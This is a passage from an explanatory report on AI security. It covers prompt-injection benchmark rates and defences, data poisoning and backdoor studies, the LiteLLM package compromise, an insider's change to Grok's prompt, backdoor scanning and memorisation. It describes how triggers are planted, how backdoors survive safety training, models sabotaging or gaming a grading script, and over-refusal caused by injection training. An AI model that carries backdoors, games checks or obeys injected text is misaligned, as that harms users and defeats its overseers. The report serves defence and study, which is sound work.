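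Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 from the July card and from Anthropic's September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1. The model used extended thinking, which means it wrote out its reasoning before acting. The safeguards for coding and computer use are detectors that inspect incoming text. The safeguard for browsing is auto mode, which adds a check on the agent's actions.

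| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts without injection safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, July | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Coding, September | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 and 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 and 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, July | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
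| Computer use, September | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, July | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |
| Browsing, September | 2.09% | 0% | 7 and 0 of 110 |

The success rate of prompt injection against the same model ranges from 0% to 91%, depending on the task, the attacker and the safeguards. The stronger coding attacker is a version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, that the company trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Even with the detectors on, it broke all 40 scenarios at least once in 200 attempts.

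Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was more vulnerable in computer use, which means operating a graphical screen with a mouse and keyboard, than in coding. VentureBeat reports from the model's February card that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed, while 17.8% of first attempts succeeded in computer use. After 200 attempts, the computer-use figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The riskiest setting varies between models, though. In the public competition, attacks succeeded most often overall against agents that called software tools directly (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%).

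Small changes in a test can also change the results. The September card reports a 4.8% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, up from 2.0% in July. Gray Swan had meanwhile enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The September card also corrects an error in earlier cards, where some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. The correction raised the success rate against Opus 5 for computer use without thinking from 0.39% to 3.57%.

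The same cards also report results for OpenAI's and Google's models. In July, attack success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark ranged from 20.0% to 43.9% after 15 attempts for the three versions of GPT-5.6. In September, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection. The other models may have had some, since Gray Swan tested them through their public services.

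Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, but more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The security vendor PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Those models include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor believes no other benchmark had broken.

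### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A fixed test uses attacks written before their author saw the defence, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

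The original evaluations may have been careful. A filter that blocks a thousand known attacks can still miss a new one, because an attacker can discard every wording that fails. Developers can also train on attacks that resemble a public test until good and better models get similar scores on it. Anthropic retired one external benchmark in 2026 because its models had achieved the best possible score, or close to it, for several releases.

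Gray Swan's benchmark uses recent attacks, but it is biased against models that participants targeted in the competitions, because some of the attacks were written for them. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets, which makes the comparison fairer but means that none of the attacks were tailored to the models in the chart. In the public competition, attacks on weaker models rarely worked on the strongest one, so Fable 5.1's 1.0% may be a poor guide to how it would fare against attackers who target it directly.

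Shade comes closer to an adaptive attacker because Gray Swan trains it on the same scenarios used in the test. For coding, though, Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on new ones. Anthropic considers the stronger version a stress test rather than a reflection of normal use, since a real attacker seldom knows the target system this well and risks detection with each attempt. That is reasonable for a stranger sending one email, but an attacker who buys the same assistant can practise on it privately, as many times as they like, before sending anything to the victim.

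### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reports of real attacks show that people try prompt injection, but seldom show whether it worked. The study of hireEZ's records found hidden injected text in about 1% of CVs. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions, apparently aimed at reviewers who use a language model to read papers for them. Some were requests for a positive review. In both cases the people responsible sought a modest personal advantage, and nobody measured how many got it.

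Many other well-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Such demonstrations show that a product has a weakness, but not how often criminals exploit it.

The laboratory rates allow a rough estimate of what an employer might expect. If 1% of 10,000 CVs contained an injection, there would be 100 attempts. At the July Gray Swan rate of 0.2% for Opus 5, most likely none would succeed. At the 3.1% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, about three would.

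This estimate could be much too low for a hiring assistant. Gray Swan counts irreversible acts such as leaking data or moving money, but hidden text in a CV only has to raise a score by a few points. A model that would never email private records to a stranger might still be influenced by a hidden list of skills. None of these benchmarks measures that influence, but an employer can measure it fairly easily by scoring the same CVs with and without the hidden text.

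### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to obey the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-Mini. In Anthropic's July figures, with thinking on and safeguards off, prompt injection succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 than against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The success rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use and from 31.5% to 3.70% in browsing.

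More capable models are not automatically more resistant to prompt injection. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, compared with 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. Training a model specifically against injection does not guarantee resistance either. Meta's SecAlign 70B, which had such training, was one of four models with freely downloadable weights in the public competition, and Dziemian and colleagues found this group generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

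Such training adds no burden for the user at the moment of use, but it can make a model too reluctant to follow instructions in documents, which people often want it to do. For example, a recruiter who attaches a hiring manager's brief and writes "follow this" expects the assistant to treat the attachment as instructions. The more firmly a model is trained to ignore instructions in documents, the more often it will refuse or overlook such requests.

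### Marking and detecting hostile text

An application can mark untrusted text before the model reads it. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft named one such method spotlighting in 2024. The software might, for example, insert an unusual character between all the words of a CV and tell the model never to follow instructions in text containing that character. In their experiments, spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 50% to less than 2%. Marking requires few resources and has little effect on ordinary work. But Nasr and colleagues defeated spotlighting, among other defences, in 2025, and it still works only if the model follows the instruction about marked text.

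Detectors work separately from the model's own judgement. Anthropic's detectors inspect the results of tool calls before the agent acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. How much protection they add depends heavily on their quality. For an earlier browser test, in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

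Detectors also help some models more than others. Against the stronger coding attacker, they cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Sonnet 5, possibly because the attacks that fooled Sonnet 5 were subtle ones that detectors also tend to miss.

Auto mode pairs these detectors with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get through. But the two may miss many of the same attacks, which would let more through. If an attack resembles an ordinary business request, the detectors could miss it, and the classifier could allow the requested action because it looks ordinary too.

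False alarms are the main drawback of detection. Suppose a detector catches 95% of CVs with hidden injections and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 100 CVs out of 10,000 contain an injection, it will flag 95 of those and 198 CVs without one. About two-thirds of the flagged applicants will have done nothing wrong, and the company will lose them unless someone reads the flagged CVs.

A classifier that guards against one risk can increase another. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like it seeks help with a cyberattack, a separate classifier passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the original coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid answer. Prompt injections succeeded in 9.77% of those requests and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. This comparison may make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is, because the classifier decided which requests reached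 each model, and Fable 5.1 may have received the milder attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Ordinary software can restrict what an agent does even after an injection has persuaded the model. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes furthest in this direction. Suppose a recruiter asks the hiring assistant to send an interview invitation to the person whose CV has just arrived. Under CaMeL the work would go as follows:

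1. A first model reads the recruiter's request but never the CV. It writes a short program that opens the CV, finds the email address and sends the standard invitation there.
2. When the program needs something from the CV, a second model reads the document. This model has no tools, and it can return only what the program asked for, in this case an email address.
3. The software running the program attaches a label to each piece of information, recording where it came from and who may see it.
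4. Before each use of a tool, the software compares those labels with rules that the company has written. A rule might allow a standard invitation to go to an address from a CV but forbid sending interviewers' notes there.

Under CaMeL, a hidden instruction to email other applicants' records fails because the model that reads it cannot add a step to the program. This protection does not depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the instruction does not help. CaMeL is much less effective at stopping an attacker from corrupting the information the agent uses. The second model might be tricked into returning the wrong address, and if its job were to score the CV, hidden text could still raise the score.

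On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an unprotected system completed 84%. A company using CaMeL also has to write and maintain its security rules. Tasks are especially difficult when the next step depends on a document's contents, because the first model has to plan without reading the document. A request such as "Deal with whatever this email asks" is close to impossible to plan, yet requests like this are part of what makes an email agent attractive.

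Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is simpler. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision. The hiring assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' CVs, searches applicant records and sends email. The company could split it into one agent that scores CVs and another that writes to candidates but never opens a CV.

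The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers agents that change records without sending anything out. An unsafe system can still pass both tests, such as an assistant that has no private data but reads CVs and rejects applicants automatically.

OpenAI's Safe Url addresses a narrower danger, the leaking of data through web addresses, which made EchoLeak possible. It checks whether an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Most browsing involves no such transfer, so the inconvenience is small. Safe Url does not stop injections meant to change the answer the user reads.

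### Asking a person to confirm

An agent can also ask the user before it takes a risky step. This works best when the step is rare and the question is specific, such as whether to send these three records to this address. An assistant that asks about every message saves its users little time, and people who see many requests may approve them without reading them. The confirmation also needs protecting, as the fake click in Claude for Chrome showed.

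Reading the agent's final answer is a poor substitute for checking its actions. The public competition rewarded attacks that left no sign in that answer, and more than 8,000 succeeded. Most products log the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complicated for people to check in practice. A recruiter should therefore see the proposed action itself, as displayed by ordinary software from the tool request, because the injection that caused the action could also affect the model's summary of it.

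### Whether prompt injection can be solved

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. In December 2025 OpenAI likewise accepted that it may never be fully solved. Seven months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted that admission with Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic more cautiously described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted.

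The disagreement is partly about what would count as a solution. A parameterised query guarantees that SQL injection will fail, however clever the wording. Anthropic's browser result is a measured attack success rate for one developer's product with auto mode on, and no measured rate can guarantee that attacks will fail. For many purposes, a low enough rate would be acceptable. Banks accept some card fraud, and an employer may decide that the hours an assistant saves justify a very small chance of a misdirected email.

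The browser figures still don't establish that the rate is low against a determined attacker. Anthropic explains that it developed the attacks in the September version of the test against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. No attack got past auto mode on Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, while one succeeded on its predecessor, Fable 5, after the session had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

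In August 2026 Johann Rehberger, who had earlier planted false memories in Gemini, reported an attack on auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that he says works 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, calls him one of the most credible researchers in the field and notes that Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Coding agents run programs and download files, so the attack may have no equivalent in a browser. Still, a safeguard with the same design as the browser's, protecting the same model, went from excellent test results to frequent failure within weeks once a skilled person had looked for its weaknesses.

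The sceptics therefore have the better case that nobody has solved prompt injection, but defences do make it much less likely to succeed. Attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.08% with auto mode on. A stranger's web page is now much less likely to take control of a well-protected browser agent than it was a year earlier. A stronger claim would require tests in which attackers train against auto mode itself, make hundreds of attempts in each scenario, and also target other companies' browsers.

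## How models are manipulated through poisoned data, backdoors and tampered components

"Model manipulation" here means an attacker changing the model or something the system is built from, though people also use the term loosely for anything from a jailbreak to a corrupted download. The resulting misbehaviour may appear in ordinary use or only in response to a trigger. An attacker who changes a hiring assistant can affect every later applicant, while hidden text in a CV usually affects the assessment of one applicant.

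Evasion is a different attack, in which a crafted input fools a model that nobody has changed. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Padding a CV with words that a scoring model overvalues would also be evasion. Checking the model for tampering does not help, because the weakness is already in the model.

An attacker can manipulate a system at any stage of its construction, from the text used to first train the model to the system prompt the developer adds last.

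### Pretraining data and the 250-document study

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes much of its text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to get something into the training data. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A defender can detect the replacement if the publisher also supplies a hash of each page, a short code that changes whenever the content does. After training, a backdoor may go unnoticed because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

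*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning larger models would require more documents, because they train on more text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

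The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each of these eight set-ups. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

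Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

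The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share of its data was therefore:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which normally trained on 12 billion tokens. The same 250 documents also worked on the largest model, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's data, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

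The researchers chose gibberish output because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They showed that a small, fixed number of examples can link a rare phrase to a change in behaviour. Teaching a model to leak records or write insecure code on command might take many more examples, but they did not test this.

Two smaller experiments tested behaviour closer to real harm. In one, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However,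 the harmful backdoor required control of fine-tuning data, which is harder for an outsider to tamper with than the web.

The study also leaves open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it. An older study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that some planted backdoors persist through safety training, more often in large models. Hubinger's team did not plant theirs during pretraining, so the two studies together do not yet demonstrate a complete attack.

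The figure of 250 counts documents that are already in the training data. Someone who publishes 250 web pages cannot know how many a developer will collect, and an ordinary quality filter would probably discard pages of gibberish. But an attacker could plausibly gain access to the data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of one well-known training collection, more than a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

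### Fine-tuning data and the effect of dilution

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Employees, outside contractors and data suppliers can influence those examples, as can applicants if the hiring assistant learns from past CVs. An attacker may want a backdoor or a general change in the model's behaviour, such as lower scores for one group of applicants. A defender might notice a cluster of near-identical examples from one source, labels that make no sense, or scores that shift after an update.

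Testing a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone can miss a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German.

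The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training does not explain the change.

In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing numbers, and the model can't tell which of them goes with the hidden trait. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task, which has no effect in an ordinary chat. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, in which the share of the trait that appears in chats containing the trigger is:

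L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of about 3% on their own and about 76% with 100,000 clean examples added. The constants were not measured, so the closeness to the observed 72% means little, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the results.

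The number lists depend on subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait through unrelated data to another model with the same starting weights. Dilution had a similar effect without subliminal learning. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on outdated bird names paired with the name Michael, adding modern bird names for other users raised the rate of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. In a more worrying test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming a grading script under a system prompt that asked for this. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers (ones at odds with what developers intend) under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

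This appears to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that the amount of clean data hardly matters. The difference probably arises because their fine-tuning sets always included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so the model could already learn to distinguish requests with the trigger from those without it. Clarke and colleagues used small models and data they created themselves, and they did not test pretraining. Unrelated clean data mostly failed to produce the effect.

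### Human feedback, searchable documents and downloaded weights

Many developers also train models on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A dishonest rater could consistently prefer harmful answers whenever a certain word appears in the request, which could turn that word into a universal jailbreak. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 result that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor of this kind. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 5% would be 5,000, probably too many for one rater but not for a company that supplies raters. To detect this, the developer can give some pairs to several people and look for raters who disagree with the others only on certain requests.

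The document store that a system searches is much easier to change. Applicants add CVs to the hiring assistant's store, interviewers add notes, and an employee with editing rights could alter the guide that lists each job's requirements. The weights stay the same, but the assistant's answers change whenever its search finds the altered document. Planting an instruction in the store is prompt injection, but a guide that wrongly lists a qualification as essential contains no instruction for a detector to find. However, the store can record who edited each document, and the application can log which documents contributed to each answer. Deleting or correcting the document removes the fault, unless the assistant has copied the altered text into memory.

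Companies often download weights that another organisation trained. That organisation could have planted a backdoor, and so could anyone who distributes an altered copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that such backdoors can survive the company's own fine-tuning. Comparing the file's hash with the one the publisher lists will reveal a change made after publication, but not a backdoor that the publisher planted.

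### A compromised software package

AI applications also depend on ordinary software packages, many of which programmers download from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone who has the credentials for a package can publish a new version. LiteLLM is a popular package that lets one program use models from many providers. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two versions of LiteLLM that contained malware.

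The attack apparently began with Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces it to a compromise of Trivy five days earlier. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy when preparing releases. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this exposed a token, a password used by software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) presents the link to Trivy only as the maintainers' belief. The attacker uploaded the malware directly to PyPI and did not change the project's public source code.

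FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts how the company's staff found the malware. An engineer's computer downloaded the new version automatically because a plugin relied on LiteLLM. A later timeline from FutureSearch puts this six minutes after the upload. The malware ran every time Python started and, through the attacker's mistake, also started Python itself, so copies multiplied until there were about 11,000 processes and the engineer had to restart the machine. InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy believed the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this mistake.

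The malware gathered cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. If it found suitable credentials, it also tried to install itself across the organisation's servers.

PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package within 2 hours and 32 minutes of the upload. In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period, so about 46% of installations must have fetched the newest version instead of a fixed earlier one. This is in line with PyPI's own estimate of 40–50%. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

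LiteLLM's maintainers say the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's longer figure is more reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine. The maintainers report that their official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, was safe because it specified exact versions of the packages it used.

There are no reports that the malware altered a model's answers. But if a company ran its hiring assistant through LiteLLM, the malware could have stolen the keys to its applicant database and email account. LiteLLM also sits between the application and the model, so an attacker who controls it can in principle read or change everything that passes between them.

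### An insider's change to Grok's system prompt

Changing the system prompt is the easiest way to change a model's behaviour, because it requires no training. Normally only the developer's staff have access to the prompt. On May 14, 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then repeatedly made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa.

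In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 in the morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, and that xAI did not name anyone. xAI responded by introducing new controls on its own employees, which strongly suggests that an insider was responsible. Outsiders have only xAI's account of what happened, and the company had an obvious interest in presenting the change as one person's breach of policy. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

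Training a model to rank the developer's instructions above everyone else's does not protect against such an attack, because the model receives the attacker's text as the developer's instructions, and a more obedient model would follow it more faithfully.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. Publication helps outsiders spot a change only if the published prompt is the one in use. Review offers more protection if the software refuses to load a prompt that a second person has not approved. Monitoring answers works best when the change is as conspicuous as Grok's. If someone told the hiring assistant to deduct five points from applicants who had worked for a certain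 competitor, recruiters might not notice for months, but an automatic comparison with the approved prompt would find the added line immediately.

### Records of origin and signed components

A company can keep a record of where each dataset, model file, package and prompt came from and who has changed it. Hashes can then show whether a file still matches that record, but not whether the original was safe. A web page that was already poisoned when the publisher first collected it will pass every later hash check.

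A digital signature shows that someone with the right key approved a file, but an attacker who steals the key can sign files too. PyPI therefore recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that gives a project's build service a short-lived credential for each release. It also produces a signed record that the release came through the project's usual process. If LiteLLM had been using this system, the malicious versions would have lacked the record, and a user who checked would have had reason to be suspicious. LiteLLM has since adopted it, though an attacker who controlled the build process could still produce a release with valid records.

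Two simpler measures would have protected a company from the LiteLLM malware. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, so reinstalling an application doesn't bring in new code. A waiting period blocks the installation of any release newer than a set age, such as the three days PyPI gives as an example. Both can delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining a waiting period with software that checks for those fixes. A waiting period also relies on someone else finding the malware before it ends. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because of a bug, and a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer than three days.

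### Screening training data

Developers who screen for poisoned documents have to check a very large amount of training data. The 260 billion tokens in the 250-document study would make up about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would remove about 155,000 of them while screening for the 250 poisoned ones. Developers can usually accept this loss, since removing a thousandth of the data does little harm.

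Recognising the poison in the first place is harder. A filter can find gibberish, but Clarke and colleagues' number lists contained no trace of German. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

A trial of new data should at least include the other examples the developer will mix it with. Clarke and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, removing features that identify a source, such as a supplier's standard template, because these could act as accidental triggers.

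### Scanning a model for backdoors

When the training data is unavailable or too large to check, a defender can examine the finished model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on about 800 backdoored models built for the study. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and their triggers included single words, phrases, references to a person and writing styles. The study assumed that the defender had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison.

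Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to search for a trigger never found the right one, and instead produced strings that worked as general jailbreaks. A much simpler method, which tried candidate words and ranked them by how often they caused the misbehaviour, found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But Hughes and colleagues had placed the real trigger in the list of candidates, alongside about 24,000 random tokens. A defender could realistically try every token on its own, but five-token phrases drawn from a list of 24,000 have about 8 × 10²¹ combinations, far too many to try.

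Other scanners have done well on narrower problems. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a scanner called BAIT that scored a perfect 1.00 in one round without any tuning. The standard backdoors in its evaluation made a model produce a specific sentence, which gives a scanner something definite to look for. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises existing detectors for largely assuming explicit, narrow triggers and failing on misinformation or triggers that depend on meaning.

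Some methods try to make the model produce output that reveals its backdoor. One samples text from the model without a prompt to see if it reproduces poisoned training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that repeatedly feeding a model its own output exposed backdoors more reliably than fixed prompts did.

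A defender may also have reason to suspect a backdoor without finding its trigger. Some of Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models had unusual scores on a truthfulness test, and many were easy to jailbreak by any means. These signs could justify rejecting a downloaded model, though a badly trained model with no backdoor might show them too.

### Why a clean test cannot rule out an unknown trigger

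Behavioural tests are good at finding models that misbehave openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor and an automated assistant five models, three of which Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The auditor identified all three and did not flag the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, whereas backdoors are designed to be hidden.

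A model with a backdoor can give the same answers as a clean model to every prompt except those containing a particular trigger phrase. Comparing their answers cannot show which model has the backdoor unless a tester happens to use that phrase, and adding more prompts helps only if one of them contains it.

Carlini and colleagues showed that random testing is a poor guide to security. It is an even poorer guide when a model has a backdoor, because the attacker already knows the trigger. They can put it in every CV they submit, so a backdoor that almost never appears in testing could work every time they use it.

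The weights contain whatever produces the hidden behaviour, so a good enough scanner could in principle find a backdoor that no test prompt sets off. Hughes and colleagues' results show that current scanners cannot do this reliably. Vassilev and colleagues advise treating the model as untrusted and designing the application to limit the harm its output can do. For the hiring assistant, the employer could have a second model from an unrelated supplier score the same CVs and ask a recruiter to read any on which the two strongly disagree. The second model is unlikely to share the first one's trigger, so the scores should differ strongly on a CV that sets off the backdoor, even though nobody knows what the trigger is.

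## How training data and other private data leak from AI systems

Developers want a model to learn general skills, but during training it may also memorize specific text, such as an applicant's phone number or a page of a novel. This can happen without any interference from an attacker. "Data leakage" often means the release of such training data, but people also use the phrase for two problems that need not involve training.

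In one kind of leak, the system discloses something from its context or from a store it can search, as when a recruiter receives another department's interview notes. An outsider can cause the same kind of leak by prompt injection, as EchoLeak showed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang mention a less obvious route. Many document stores save each text as an embedding, and the pattern of which stored texts lie closest to a query can reveal information. The main remedy is ordinary access control, which the software should apply before the search rather than leaving the model to decide what to withhold.

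Private data also leaks when staff paste secrets into outside services. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Samsung had banned its employees from using tools such as ChatGPT after some uploaded sensitive source code. Once text leaves the company, the provider's terms largely determine how long it is stored and whether it becomes training data. A court can override those terms. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, and the order stayed in effect for several months. A company can reduce the risk with a contract that rules out training and an approved tool that staff find as convenient as the public ones.

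### Why models memorise

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of each token that came next in the training text. General patterns such as grammar and common facts are enough to predict most text. But no pattern predicts the last four digits of a phone number, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing something about that particular number. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a model may need to memorise rare examples to do well on rare cases, since there is no way to tell in advance which examples will be useful. If so, even careful training can lead to memorisation.

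The probability that a model reproduces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage y of n tokens that follows a prompt p:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it has about a 61% chance of reproducing the whole passage word for word. At 0.9 per token the chance drops to 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is about one in a quadrillion. A long exact copy is therefore strong evidence that the model memorised the passage.

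Language models reproduce text far more often when it is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that a sequence appearing ten times in the training data was generated, on average, about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once.

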